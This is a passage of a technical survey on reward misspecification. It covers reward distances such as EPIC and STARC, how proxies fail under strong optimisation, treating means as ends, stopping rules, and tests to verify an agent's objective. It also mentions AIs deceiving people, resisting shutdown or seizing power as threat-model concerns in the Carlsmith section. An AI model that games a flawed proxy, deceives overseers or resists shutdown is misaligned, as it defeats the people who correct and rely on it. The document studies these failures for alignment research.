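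### Which rewards agree under all dynamics

One response is to require two rewards to rank policies the same way under every transition function. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that, at a given discount rate, two rewards can meet this requirement even if they are not related by shaping and positive scaling.

If two rewards must rank every gamble over courses of events from the same starting state the same way, they can differ only by shaping and scaling. But an agent cannot choose between all such gambles. The two rewards in the earlier button example rank a guaranteed red light and a guaranteed green light differently, but the button has fixed odds in any one environment, so the agent never faces that choice.

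A distance like EPIC, which is zero only for rewards related by shaping and scaling, is therefore stricter than its purpose requires. That work does not establish exactly which rewards share an ordering under all transition functions, and the question may still be open.

### One distance for all environments or one for each

Gleave and colleagues point out a limit on any distance that ignores the environment. They give the example of an environment that moves to a random state whatever the agent does. If rewards depend only on the state, following the wrong reward there causes no regret. A distance that is positive for two such rewards therefore cannot be a lower bound on regret in every environment, even after being multiplied by some positive constant. This means that a large environment-free distance cannot prove that regret will be high, although a small one can guarantee that it will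 be low.

Considering only the worst environment doesn't solve this if one measures the loss as a share of what is at stake. Suppose the true values of A, B and C are 1, 0.6 and 0, and a nearly perfect proxy gives 1, 0.59 and 0. An environment may require the agent to choose between B and a gamble with a 59.5% chance of A and otherwise C. The true reward favours B by 0.005, but the proxy favours the gamble by the same amount, so an agent that follows the proxy loses 100% of what is at stake, although that is only 0.005. For single choices, the worst share over all environments is 100% for every proxy that can't be obtained by multiplying the true values by a positive number and adding a constant. An environment-free distance can therefore be informative only about absolute losses, or about losses relative to a fixed scale, such as the size of the reward in EPIC's bound.

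People who prefer an environment-specific distance can object that a distance that ignores the environment raises too many false alarms. On the dry road, the proxy that gives 40 for a crash is harmless, and its STARC distance from the true reward is 0. If both rewards depend only on the state reached, and all three states have equal weight, the EPIC distance is 0.997. Skalse and Abate show that next-state redistribution alone can always produce rewards whose EPIC distance is arbitrarily close to 1. The usual models of behaviour predict the same behaviour for such rewards, so no learner that relies on these models could have a useful bound on EPIC distance, even if all its assumptions were correct. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* calls stricter forms of equivalence redundant for this reason.

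The other side can reply that 0.997 is a useful warning, because on an icy road this proxy makes the agent drive when it should stay. If a learning method cannot meet a standard, it may be better to collect different data, such as comparisons of complete courses of events, than to lower the standard. EPIC also had some practical success in PointMaze, where it separated good learned rewards from bad ones even after the wall moved.

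An environment-specific distance has to be recomputed whenever the dynamics or the discount rate changes. This is easy in a small simulator. Outside one, somebody has to know the new transition function before the agent acts on the old objective, and a distance of zero under a slightly wrong transition function doesn't guarantee that the objectives are close under the real one. This lack of a guarantee seems the more serious problem for alignment, since people most need one in situations they haven't been able to model.

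If people can put limits on how much the environment will change, they can require the proxy to be accurate only within those limits. The average reward of an action depends linearly on the probabilities of its outcomes, so if the proxy's average for driving is within ε of the true average at crash risks of 5% and 25%, it is within ε at every risk in between. The proxy that gives 40 for a crash fails this test. It is exactly right at a risk of 10%, but at 25% it values driving at 10 when the true value is −5.

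The same holds for any set of transition functions that are mixtures of a few extreme ones. Checking every state and action under the extreme functions is enough to bound the error in expected return by ε/(1 − γ) for the whole set, but not for changes left out of it. Like the earlier uniform bounds, this one is sensitive to scale and shaping, but it applies to averages instead of individual steps.

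## How small a distance must be under strong optimisation

Two close objectives can also diverge as the agent optimises harder, even if the environment stays the same. Most measures of closeness, unlike a uniform bound, give no guarantee against this. For those measures, it matters how small the distance has to be, and whether any distance above zero is small enough.

Cross and colleagues model the extreme case, in which people train an agent until its objective passes a test of how close it is to their own, then let it optimise the world with ever-growing power.

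### Optimisation without limit

In this model, an optimiser takes a starting distribution over states of the world and shifts it towards states with high proxy value. At power k = 0, the distribution stays the same. As k rises, the expected proxy value never falls, and in the limit all the probability is on states whose proxy value is arbitrarily close to the maximum. A standard example is the Boltzmann optimiser, which multiplies the starting probability of each state x by exp(k·R̂(x)) and rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1.

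A proxy is catastrophic if the expected true value falls to its minimum in the limit, for every starting distribution and every optimiser. It is η-catastrophic if the expected true value ends up at η or below. The definition is demanding because a proxy doesn't meet it if even one optimiser avoids that outcome.

Cross and colleagues give the example of a railway junction where an agent sets two switches, one for each of two approaching trains:

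| Switches | True value | Proxy value |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only the second train turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only the first train turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the crash has a starting probability of 1% and the other three states have 33% each. A Boltzmann optimiser then produces these results:

| Power k | Probability of a crash | Expected true value |
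|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.66 |
| 10 | 7% | 0.81 |
| 30 | 38% | 0.56 |
| 50 | 82% | 0.16 |
| 100 | over 99% | 0.001 |

Anyone who evaluated this agent at k = 10 would conclude that the proxy works.

### A few wrong states

The simplest test requires the proxy to match the true values exactly on all but a fraction β of the states. If people value no state at exactly 1 and don't value all states equally, a catastrophic proxy passes as soon as β is large enough to permit a single disagreement. The proof is the same as in the railway example, where the proxy gives the worst state a score of 1 and matches the true values everywhere else. Ruling out such a proxy requires β to be below 1/4 with two switches, which give four states, and below one in a million with 20 switches, which give over a million states. With β that small, the only proxy that passes is the true objective.

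The result is less severe if people regard some states as perfect. With P perfect states out of N, and at least three different levels of true value, a catastrophic proxy exists if and only if β is at least (P + 1)/N. The proxy has to lower the value of every perfect state as well as raise that of the worst one, because otherwise some optimiser could choose a perfect state.

A proxy that doesn't count as catastrophic can still lead to bad outcomes. If letting both trains go straight were worth 1, the proxy above would score it the same as the crash. The proxy would no longer count as catastrophic, but a Boltzmann optimiser that started with equal probabilities would end up crashing the trains half the time.

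Cross and colleagues consider a continuous world, in which a state is represented by n numbers between 0 and 1, and assume that both objectives vary continuously and range from exactly 0 to exactly 1. A proxy passes the test if, for states drawn from some probability density, it differs from the true objective by more than a tolerance α with probability less than β. For every true objective, and any α and β between 0 and 1, however small, some catastrophic proxy passes.

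The construction clips the true objective to the range from α/2 to 1 − α/2 (or from 1/4 to 3/4 for large α). It then adds a thin spike that rises to 1 at the worst state, making it the only state with a score of 1, and another that falls to 0 somewhere else so that the proxy still covers the full range. Outside the spikes the proxy is well within the tolerance, and the spikes can be thin enough that the test nearly always misses them.

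To see how much power it takes to find the harmful spike, suppose each state is a number x whose true value is also x, α is 0.1 and β is 0.001. Putting the harmful spike at x = 0 with a width of 0.0003 leaves room for the other spike. A test on 1,000 random states has a 74% chance of missing the harmful one. A Boltzmann optimiser that starts from a uniform distribution puts half its probability on the harmful spike at about k = 210. If β is a thousand times smaller and the spikes are a thousand times thinner, it does so at about k = 360. Making β a thousand times stricter therefore allows only 70% more safe optimisation. Cutting the tolerance α to a tenth has a larger effect, because it limits how far the spike can rise above the other scores, so the optimiser needs about ten times as much power to prefer it.

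The theorem assumes that the test has no chance of drawing any particular state. If there is a single worst state and the test always checks it, no proxy that passes is fully catastrophic. But for every η above 0, some η-catastrophic proxy still passes, because its spike can be right next to the worst state.

### The wrong exchange rate

Another test requires the agent to care about everything people care about. True value depends on several attributes, such as happiness and beauty, and rises with each of them. The proxy must also rise with each attribute, but it may trade them off at different rates.

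Cross and colleagues prove that, if the attributes are bounded, an η-catastrophic proxy of this kind exists if and only if some state on the frontier has a true value of η or less. The frontier consists of the states where no attribute can improve unless another gets worse. Every state on the frontier is the unique maximum of some proxy that passes the test.

In Neth's example of happiness x and beauty y, a proxy that ignores beauty leads to a state worth 4.25, while the best state is worth 6.64. The proxy x + 0.05y, which values beauty at a twentieth of happiness, leads to the same state. An agent optimising it cares about beauty but produces none, because even the first bit would reduce happiness by more than a twentieth as much. In the paper's own example, a restaurant agent that values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction may give up satisfaction entirely to serve more meals.

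But the damage is limited, because the agent always ends up on the frontier. In the happiness and beauty example, no proxy of this kind leads to a state worth less than 4.25. Total catastrophe could happen only if the worst possible state were on the frontier, which Cross and colleagues consider possible but not very natural.

### How likely such proxies are

All three theorems show only that bad proxies exist, not that training would produce one. Cross and colleagues expect that under a strict test the most natural proxies would be well aligned. A network seems unlikely to learn a spike at exactly the worst state by accident.

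Estimating the probability requires a prior distribution over proxies. An obvious choice is one that favours simple functions, since there is evidence that machine learning favours them too. But a function's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it, and the right choice of language can make any given function as probable or improbable as one likes. To estimate the probability, one would need to find out which functions are simple for a real training process, and nobody has done that for this model.

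The existence proofs still matter for anyone who wants a guarantee, because they show that a proxy can pass the test and still be unsafe to optimise without limit. Cross and colleagues suggest building agents that don't maximise, such as quantilizers, which choose at random from the top share of options. In the example with the spike at x = 0, a quantilizer that picks from the top 1% of states lands on the spike about once in 600 tries, and otherwise gets a true value above 0.95.

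### A small reward for the means

A spike at the worst state is artificial, but a more ordinary mistake can have the same effect. People often want things only because they lead to something else. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that if a proxy values such a thing even slightly for its own sake, the best policy under the proxy can be the worst under the true objective.

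The environment has three states. In the common state, the reward is 0, and an agent that tries to move on succeeds with a small probability ε at each step. It then enters an instrumental state with a reward of −1, where it can stay or move on to the terminal goal. The terminal goal gives a large reward M, and the agent then returns to the common state. Performance is the average reward per step.

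With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, an agent that always moves on earns an average true reward of ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε) ≈ 0.97, the highest possible. The proxy in the paper's example gives M/20 = 5 in the instrumental state and matches the true reward in the other two. Under this proxy, the full cycle earns an average of only about 1.03, because the agent spends nearly all its time waiting in the common state, whereas staying in the instrumental state earns 5 on every step. An agent that optimises the proxy therefore stays there, and its true average reward is −1, the lowest possible.

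A much smaller error has the same result, because any proxy reward above 0.99 for the instrumental state is enough. If the proxy gives 1 where the true reward is −1, the error is 2 on a scale from −1 to 100. The actual loss is 1.97 per step, which is within the 4 that the 2ε bound allows here. The error looks small only in comparison with M, a reward that the agent can rarely collect.

Marklund and colleagues measure this kind of mistake by how much a proxy mixes the value of each state into the true reward. A state's value is the total future reward, relative to the long-run average, that a person would expect from it under the best policy. A proxy has a degree of conflation β if it equals (1 − β) times the reward plus β times the value, up to scale and an added constant. They prove that for any β above 0, the optimal policy for the proxy has an average true reward of −1 if M is large enough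 and ε is small enough. With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, a β just over 2% is enough.

Potential shaping can also use the value of states, but the rewards it adds cancel out over time, whereas the conflated proxy rewards the agent again for every step it stays in a state.

Reward learning can easily produce this mistake. Someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream may dislike vegetables but want to be healthy. The usual method assumes that people choose between short sequences of events by adding up the rewards in each, but people also consider what is likely to happen next. Marklund and colleagues prove that the method learns the value function, up to a constant, if people compare single steps from the same state, take the value of the next state into account, and make enough comparisons to link all the states. When people compare longer sequences, the method learns a mixture of reward and value.

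The theorem about severe misalignment covers only the three-state environment, but many other environments share two of its features. The most rewarding states are hard to revisit, and some useful but unrewarding state is easy to revisit. For example, in Atari experiments that Ibarz and colleagues published in 2018, an agent playing Montezuma's Revenge had to use a ladder to get a key. With a learned reward, it stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

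### Closeness in bits

A year later, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, measured closeness by the mutual information between the proxy and the true reward, which is the number of bits that one conveys about the other. This number can't exceed the length of the message from which the agent learned the proxy. Telling the agent which of two outcomes is better conveys at most one bit.

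The paper considers rewards that depend only on outcomes, not on how the agent brings them about. It defines catastrophe as performance below a threshold t, which lies between the performance of two robots. The first has an untrained network, so it falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The second is highly capable but maximises a random objective, so it rearranges the world into something nobody wants.

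Let q be the expected true reward from optimising the best objective that one could choose without any information, plus half the standard deviation. Let p be the largest probability, over all outcomes, that a capable agent could bring about that particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. Marklund and colleagues prove that a safe proxy must convey at least

(1/p) · [t log₂(t/q) + (1 − t) log₂((1 − t)/(1 − q))]

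bits. The factor in brackets reflects how much information it takes to pick out a good outcome. The factor 1/p is there because the agent may be unable to reach that outcome, so the proxy has to be right about a long list of alternatives.

With t = 0.5 and q = 0.01, the bracketed term is 2.3 bits. If p is one in a billion, a safe proxy needs at least 2.3 billion bits, which is more than two billion comparisons by people. Marklund and colleagues estimate that, for a coding agent, specifying one outcome could take terabytes and the list would contain millions or billions of outcomes. But the bracketed term grows only with the logarithm of 1/q. It is about 165 bits even at q = 10⁻¹⁰⁰, so reaching terabytes would require a vastly smaller q.

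The theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning one doesn't help predict another. Human preferences don't fit this assumption, since someone who dislikes one blackout will dislike most blackouts. The paper relaxes it by grouping outcomes into cells within which the reward is constant, so that p becomes the probability of reaching a cell. It argues that p can stay just as small, but only for the case where either all the outcomes in a cell are attainable or none are. For a broad cell such as "the power stays on and nobody is hurt", a capable agent could probably reach at least one of the outcomes in almost any environment, so 1/p would be close to 1 and the bound would be much weaker.

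Another weakness of information as a measure of closeness is that the negative of the true reward conveys exactly as much information about the true reward as the true reward itself does. So a large number of bits can't be sufficient for safety, though it may be necessary.

The more useful result concerns weaker agents, which Marklund and colleagues model by penalising departures from the best uninformed policies. They prove that for any number of bits above zero, some proxy within that budget and some level of optimisation produce better results than any uninformed policy. This result, which they call Goldilocks' law, requires that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in true reward. So a proxy that is far too crude for a powerful agent can still be useful to a limited one, as the railway proxy was at k = 10. The proof doesn't show how to find the right level of optimisation.

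### Why true return rises and then falls

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains this pattern geometrically and uses the explanation to derive a rule for when to stop optimising. The paper measures the distance between two rewards by the angle between them, which is a STARC metric. The angle is taken in the space of visit counts, where all policies together form a solid with flat sides.

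Suppose an agent always moves in the direction that raises its proxy return fastest. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is below 90 degrees, and the agent starts inside the solid, its true return rises too. When the agent hits a side, it can no longer move straight towards higher proxy return, so it slides along the side in a new direction, which may lower the true return. Each further side forces another turn, and the agent gains less proxy return per unit of distance after each one. The later parts of training are therefore the most likely to lower the true return.

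For example, suppose the three outcomes A, B and C have true values 1, 0.6 and 0 and proxy values 0.9, 1 and 0, which puts the proxy at an angle of 29 degrees to the true reward. An agent that starts by choosing at random has a true return of 0.53. It first shifts from C towards both A and B, until it never chooses C and chooses A 47% of the time, which raises its true return to 0.79. After that, it can raise the proxy return only by replacing A with B, and its true return falls to 0.6 once it always chooses B.

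In the original test case, where the proxy values are 1, 0 and 0.6, the angle is 73 degrees, but the true return never falls. It rises to 0.63 as the agent stops choosing B, and then to 1 as the agent replaces C with A. A smaller angle generally makes a fall less likely, but the shape of the solid also affects whether one happens.

This shape explains why treating means as ends can do so much damage. If the proxy gives 1 instead of −1 for the instrumental state, the angle between the two rewards, in the space of state visit frequencies, is only about one degree. But because the agent can rarely visit the terminal goal, the set of policies is an extremely flat triangle, and turning the reward by one degree makes a different corner optimal.

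Karwowski and colleagues estimated how often the true return rises and then falls as a proxy is optimised. They drew random pairs of rewards in grid worlds, randomly generated environments and branching trees, and mixed each pair in different proportions to get proxies at various distances from the true reward. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 data points. This percentage depends on how they generated the rewards, so it is not an estimate of the risk with proxies that people write or train.

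### When to stop

Someone who knows that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ can work out when to stop. If the agent's next step is at an angle φ to the proxy, every reward within θ of the proxy is sure to rise only if φ + θ is below 90 degrees. In terms of returns, the agent should stop as soon as

(rise in proxy return) / (distance moved) < sin θ · ‖R̂‖

where ‖R̂‖ is the length of the proxy after removing the parts that make no difference to the policy ordering. Karwowski and colleagues prove that, if the gain per unit of distance keeps shrinking, this stopping point has the best worst case along the agent's path, over all true rewards of a given size within the angle.

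With the 29-degree proxy, the rule stops the agent as soon as it has given up C, so it keeps a true return of 0.79 instead of falling to 0.6. The rule does even better in the three-state example. With θ set to one degree, an agent that starts from random behaviour stops at the policy that always moves on, which has the highest possible true return.

In the test case, however, the rule stops the agent at 62.5% A and 37.5% C, with a true return of 0.63, when continuing would have raised it to 1. This is the same policy that the max–min method chose earlier, because in both cases another reward at the same angle makes C the best outcome.

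The experiments had similar results. Stopping early prevented a fall in every case, but lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of the environment. The losses were smaller when θ was small. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the method mainly where avoiding a fall is essential.

The rule also needs a value for θ. If the estimate is too high, the agent only stops too soon, but if it is too low, the result can be as bad as with no rule. One can estimate θ by having experts judge a sample of steps, or from the amount of data behind a learned reward, but the guarantee depends on how accurate that estimate is.

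### Whether all states should count equally

The angle gives every combination of state and action the same weight, however rarely the agent encounters it. In an online discussion of the paper, a critic called this a very strange choice, arguing that two objectives are close only if they give similar expected values over likely futures.

One of the paper's authors replied that equal weights follow naturally from the mathematics and relate to generalisation, since a small angle means the rewards are similar across most states. Real policies visit only a few states, and two rewards can look close there but be far apart elsewhere. Paying for dead snakes looked close to the real goal as long as people were killing wild snakes, but the angle between the two objectives was always large. The author conceded that the formal distance often won't match how close two rewards seem, and that many quantities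 in the method are hard to estimate.

The geometry doesn't require equal weights. The stopping rule remains valid when the axes of the space are stretched or shrunk, as long as the same scale applies to the angle and to the distance moved. If each state and action is weighted by how often a reference policy visits it, the cosine of the angle becomes the correlation between the rewards under that policy, and the squared distance from the policy becomes the χ² divergence. The stopping condition, applied to the whole distance from the reference policy, is then the same as the condition for a guaranteed improvement in *Correlated Proxies*.

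Changing the weights trades one difficulty for another. Weights from a reference policy make the angle easy to estimate from ordinary behaviour, but any move to a rarely visited state counts as a long distance, so the agent has to stop soon. Equal weights let the agent go further, but someone has to know that the proxy is accurate in states nobody has visited. Equal weights can also exaggerate differences that hardly matter, as with the car that starts on ice one morning in a thousand.

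### A margin that shrinks with capability

These results fit the view that a proxy is good enough for an agent of a given capability if its error is within some margin, and that this margin shrinks as the agent gets more capable. Many things people value occur together in the states that are easy to reach. A proxy that covers only some of them still works for a weak agent, which can't easily raise one without raising the others, but a stronger agent can find ways to raise some without the others.

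In the railway example one can calculate the margin. Suppose the proxy is right about the other three states, and ask how high it can score the crash before optimisation leaves people worse off than the starting value of 0.66:

| Power k | Highest safe score for the crash |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.15 |
| 30 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 0.92 |
| No limit | just below 0.90 |

At k = 10, the proxy can safely give the crash any score up to 1. This margin shrinks as optimisation power increases, but not to zero. Even with unlimited power, the proxy is safe as long as it scores the crash below the best state, so an error of 0.89 about the crash is harmless. Not every error is fatal, and the theorems of Cross and colleagues are bleak because their tests allow an error of any size in a few places.

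If the margin shrinks but methods for learning human values also improve, safety depends on which happens faster, and the mathematics doesn't settle that. The answer depends on how easily a capable agent can separate the things people value, and on whether people can still judge its results well enough to correct the proxy.

### How general fragility is

Many arguments about the danger of advanced AI rest on the assumption that human value is fragile, meaning that extreme optimisation for slightly wrong values leads to a world that people would consider nearly worthless. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith accepts this for AIs that care about long-term outcomes and optimise for them extremely hard. He argues that people should instead aim to build AIs that follow instructions safely, and that this goal tolerates larger errors.

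That purpose depends mostly on whether the AI rejects options such as deceiving people or resisting shutdown. The motivation to reject them is about actions, and it has to work only on the inputs that the AI actually receives. Carlsmith compares this to image classifiers, which may be reliable enough to use even though people can fool them with specially altered pictures. The bound in bits doesn't rule out this approach, because it covers only rewards that depend on outcomes.

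He has questioned elsewhere how widely fragility applies, even for values about outcomes. Some pairs of different values don't conflict at all. For example, an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible fully satisfies an agent that wants at least one paperclip. An agent that gives some weight to what others want may leave them a good deal of what they value, particularly if they are easy to satisfy. People who care mainly about preventing suffering may not mind a universe full of paperclips. When two sets of values are similar, such as honesty and a slightly distorted version of honesty, it may take very strong optimisation for their results to diverge. Whether advanced AIs will optimise that hard is a separate empirical question.

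The theorems support some of these doubts, because fragility depends on the kind of error, the shape of what is possible and the strength of the optimiser. No single distance is therefore safe or unsafe in general. But these doubts don't make the alternative safe. Carlsmith acknowledges that an AI with some long-term goals might look for a harmful strategy that its scruples don't cover, and that strange motivations make its behaviour in new situations harder to predict. If AIs are smarter than people and have motivations alien to them, he considers it extremely dangerous to rely on those AIs to turn down chances to seize power.

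## What a verification test must check

People who want to use an agent need a way to check that its objective is close enough to theirs. Brown and colleagues compare such a check to a driving test, which is short, works for any candidate and ends in a pass or a fail. They look for the smallest set of questions that keeps two error rates below chosen limits. The false positive rate is the chance that an agent passes when its objective is not close enough, and the false negative rate is the chance that an agent fails when its objective is close enough.

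Each notion of closeness calls for different observations:

| Notion | What to observe | Where to sample | Knowledge of the dynamics | What a passing agent could still hide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform bound | True and proxy rewards, or choices that reveal them | Every step | None | Errors of up to ε per step, which can add up over a long task |
| Agreement on the best policies | The agent's actions, or its preferences between the best action and the others | Every state it might start in or reach | Enough to know which actions are truly best | A wrong ranking of everything below the best |
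| Equivalence in every environment (EPIC) | True and proxy rewards | A broad range of steps, including some that are impossible today | None | A large error on steps that the coverage distribution rarely includes |
| Ranking of all policies in one environment (STARC) | True and proxy rewards | Every possible step in that environment | The full transition function | Wrong rewards for outcomes the agent can't control yet, such as 40 for a crash |
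| Agreement on sampled cases | Returns of recorded episodes, or preferences between them | The situations in which the agent will work | None beyond the recordings | Anything outside the sample and, if the test uses only rankings, the size of an error |

In the test case with outcomes A, B and C, watching the agent choose A never reveals its error about B and C, but asking it once whether it prefers B or C would reveal the error.

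Because people can seldom supply true rewards for single steps, tests outside simulators rely mostly on preferences and actions.

### Turning a policy into questions

Brown and colleagues assume that a reward is a weighted sum of features that the human and the robot share. The value of an action is then w · Φ(s, a), where w contains the weights and Φ(s, a) is the expected discounted total of each feature if the robot takes action a in state s and then follows the human's best policy. For every state, every action a that is best for the human and every worse action b, the robot's weights w′ must satisfy

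w′ · [Φ(s, a) − Φ(s, b)] > 0

Each inequality restricts the possible weights to a half-space, and the weights that satisfy all of them form the intersection of these half-spaces. Brown and colleagues prove that if a robot's weights are in this intersection and it always acts optimally by its own reward, it follows only policies that are also optimal for the human.

Suppose a delivery robot has two features, the minutes it travels and the flower beds it crosses. Its owner's weights are −1 per minute and −5 per bed. At each of four corners the robot chooses between two routes. Write t for the robot's own penalty per minute and b for its penalty per bed, and ignore discounting:

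| Corner | Better route for the owner | Worse route | Condition on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 minutes, no bed | 3 minutes, one bed | b > 3t |
| 2 | 2 minutes, one bed | 10 minutes, no bed | b < 8t |
| 3 | 4 minutes, no bed | 3 minutes, one bed | b > t |
| 4 | 2 minutes, no bed | 5 minutes, no bed | t > 0 |

A robot with t = 1 and b = 4 meets all four conditions, although its reward differs from the owner's. With t = 1 and b = 2, it fails at corner 1, where it would cross the bed and lower the owner's reward by 2.

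The inequalities have to be strict because allowing equality would admit rewards under which the robot might cross the bed. Ng and Russell's earlier work describes the set of all rewards for which a given policy is optimal, and that set has the same form but allows equality. It therefore includes such rewards as t = b = 0, which makes every policy optimal, and t = 1 with b = 3, which makes the two routes at corner 1 equally good.

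The strict test can also reject an aligned robot if the owner considers two routes equally good and better than all others. A robot that always takes one of them serves the owner as well as possible, but it fails the test if it ranks the other below some worse route. If the owner has a single best action in every state, the test accepts exactly the aligned robots.

### Removing redundant questions

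Two of the four questions are unnecessary. Corners 1 and 2 together require 3t < b < 8t, which is possible only if t is positive, so corner 4 adds no further constraint. If t is positive and b exceeds 3t, b also exceeds t, so corner 3 adds none either.

For longer lists, Brown and colleagues use linear programming. They set one condition aside and search for weights that meet all the others but violate that one. If no such weights exist, they delete the condition. A single pass through the list removes every redundant question.

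The length of the test then depends more on the features than on the size of the world. In one grid world, the goal is worth 50, ordinary ground −1 and water −50. Two preference questions are enough there to establish that the robot prefers reaching the goal to wandering about, and crossing ground to crossing water.

### What kind of answer the robot gives

The number of questions also depends on what the tester can ask. Here k is the number of features, and d is the largest number of states to which a single action can lead:

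| Query | Number needed | Delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| The weights themselves | 1 | 1 |
| Rewards of single states | At most k | 2 |
| Values of states and actions | At most k(d + 1) | 4 |
| Preferences between courses of events | One per remaining condition, or more if outcomes depend on chance | 2 |

With reward queries, the tester could ask for the rewards of a minute on the path, which is −t, and a minute spent crossing a bed, which is −t − b. These two answers determine both weights. Value queries recover the same rewards by subtraction, because the immediate reward equals the value of an action minus the discounted expected value of the next state. Recovering each reward requires one action value and up to d state values.

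Each preference gives one inequality. The outcome of each of the robot's routes is certain, so the robot's two remaining conditions are already comparisons between routes. When outcomes depend on chance, the feature totals from a single course of events usually differ from the expected totals, so the tester needs more comparisons to enclose the right set. Brown and colleagues rely on an earlier result that random comparisons shrink the set of remaining weights exponentially, so the number needed grows only logarithmically with the desired accuracy.

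All these guarantees assume that the robot optimises perfectly, answers truthfully and has no features of its own. A robot that also likes driving through puddles would pass the delivery test, because none of the routes contains a puddle.

### Testing by actions alone

Often a tester can see only what the agent does. Brown and colleagues prove that no finite number of observed actions can verify exact alignment, because the agent may choose at random. If the robot crosses the bed at corner 1 one time in 20, there is a 36% chance that it won't do so in 20 visits. Reducing this chance below 5% takes 59 visits, and even if the tester sees no mistake in all 59, the robot might still make it at a lower rate.

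Allowing a small regret makes this less of a problem, because rare mistakes add little regret on average. Crossing the bed one time in 20 adds an average regret of 0.1 per visit. If the tolerance is 0.1, 59 visits without a mistake are good evidence that the average regret at corner 1 is within it.

A large world has too many corners for this. Choosing the best set of states to test would mean listing the misaligned policies, estimating how often each gives itself away in each state, and searching through combinations of states. Brown and colleagues consider this intractable in all but the simplest domains, so they try three shortcuts in random grid worlds:

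- Testing the states where the choice of action matters most takes many queries. The number grows with the grid even when the number of features stays the same, because many states test the same thing.
- Testing the states along routes that would best teach someone the reward takes fewer queries and is almost always accurate.
- Testing only the states behind the non-redundant conditions takes fewer queries still, but lets more misaligned agents through.

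None of the three tests rejects an aligned agent, since any optimal action counts as correct. Tests that use the agent's weights or its answers to preference queries made no errors in these experiments, as the theory predicts for agents that meet its assumptions.

### When the human can't write down a reward

The same approach can start from human preferences instead of a known reward. In a simulated driving task, Brown and colleagues collected a person's preferences between pairs of drives and used them to estimate that person's reward. To allow a tolerance of ε, they dropped questions in which the two drives differed in estimated value by less than ε. They then removed redundant questions.

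In experiments with a simulated human, the researchers counted a reward as aligned if it agreed with the human's reward on a pool of more than 1,000 preference questions. By that standard, the best tests classified every sampled reward correctly, and one needed only six of the original 100 questions. Collecting more than 50 preferences hardly improved accuracy. The tests were predicting answers to more questions of the same kind, so their accuracy is weak evidence about regret.

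In a pilot study that used the researchers' own preferences, accuracy peaked at 72% on a set of rewards designed to be about half aligned. The labels were also weak, because the researchers called a reward aligned if a single drive optimised for it looked reasonable. They admit that this ignores states a reasonable drive would hardly ever reach.

In another experiment, the extra questions were generated at random, and almost no reward passed. Most random questions compare two bad drives, and a car can drive well even if its reward ranks those incorrectly. With such questions, the test checks the whole ranking instead of the best policy.

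### Two environments that stand for all others

A robot with t = 1 and b = 7.9 passes the delivery test. But in another garden where crossing one bed saves 7.5 minutes, it would take the long way round and leave the owner 2.5 worse off. A tester who knows the other gardens in advance can add their conditions to the list. For example, if crossing some beds in a garden saves 4 minutes and crossing others saves 6, the robot must also satisfy 4t < b < 6t.

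For environments that nobody can list, Brown and colleagues use the uniform bound, which keeps the regret to at most ε under any dynamics if the two rewards differ by at most δ = ε(1 − γ)/2 in every state. To check this without reading the robot's reward, the tester builds two artificial environments. In each state s, the robot can stay there forever or take a gamble that leads to the best state with probability α and otherwise to the worst. The true rewards R(s) run from 0 to 1:

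- In one environment α is R(s) − δ, so the robot should always stay.
- In the other α is R(s) + δ, so it should always gamble.

If an agent's rewards also run from 0 to 1 and it gets every choice right, its reward for each state must be within δ of the true reward. In the test case with δ = 0.1, the agent chooses either B or a 50/50 gamble between A and C. B is the right choice because its true value is 0.6 and the gamble's is 0.5. The proxy gives B a value of 0 and the gamble 0.8, so an agent using it picks the gamble and fails. The proxy with values 1, 0.01 and 0, which had a perfect Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, fails on the same question.

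Brown and colleagues count this as two queries, regardless of the number of states. An earlier method that learns the reward to the same precision needs a number of queries that grows with the logarithms of |S| and 1/ε. However, the tester has to read a whole policy for each query, which with 1,000 states means checking 998 choices in each environment. The tester also has to be able to build an environment in which every state offers a gamble on the best and worst outcomes.

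The proof covers only robots that pass the test. A robot that overrates one state by slightly more than δ fails, although its regret could never be much above ε/2. The proof also divides by the range of the robot's rewards, so it doesn't cover a robot whose rewards are all equal and that happens to make the right choices.

### One stand-in for many agents

A tester with many candidate rewards to check can measure their distances from the stand-in reward that Gleave and colleagues suggest. If the stand-in is within ε of the true reward, then by the triangle inequality each distance is off by at most ε. If the measurement itself can be off by up to η, the total error is at most ε + η.

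Suppose ε is 0.05 and the tester accepts candidates with a true distance of up to 0.2. A candidate measured at 0.10 passes, because its true distance is at most 0.15. One measured at 0.30 fails, because its true distance is at least 0.25. One measured at 0.18 could be on either side of the limit. The order of two candidates is certain only if their measured distances differ by more than 2ε, so the candidate measured at 0.18 might actually be closer than the one measured at 0.10.

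The guaranteed correlation falls quickly when two comparisons are chained. If the stand-in has a correlation of 0.95 with the true reward, and the candidate has a correlation of 0.95 with the stand-in, each Pearson distance is 0.158. The distances sum to 0.316, so the correlation between the candidate and the true reward is only guaranteed to be at least 0.80. For ranking accuracy on a fixed set of pairs, the error rates can add up. If the stand-in agrees with people on 95% of pairs and the candidate agrees with the stand-in on 90%, the candidate agrees with people on at least 85%.

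This method doesn't work for the regret of the best policy, which violates the triangle inequality. Suppose the true values of options A, B and C are 1, 0.6 and 0, and the stand-in's values are 1, 0 and 0.99. The stand-in's best policy is to choose A, which is also the best option under the true values, so its regret is zero. A candidate that always chooses C has a regret of 0.01 under the stand-in but 1 under the true values. A stand-in whose best policy has zero regret can therefore be useless for judging other agents.

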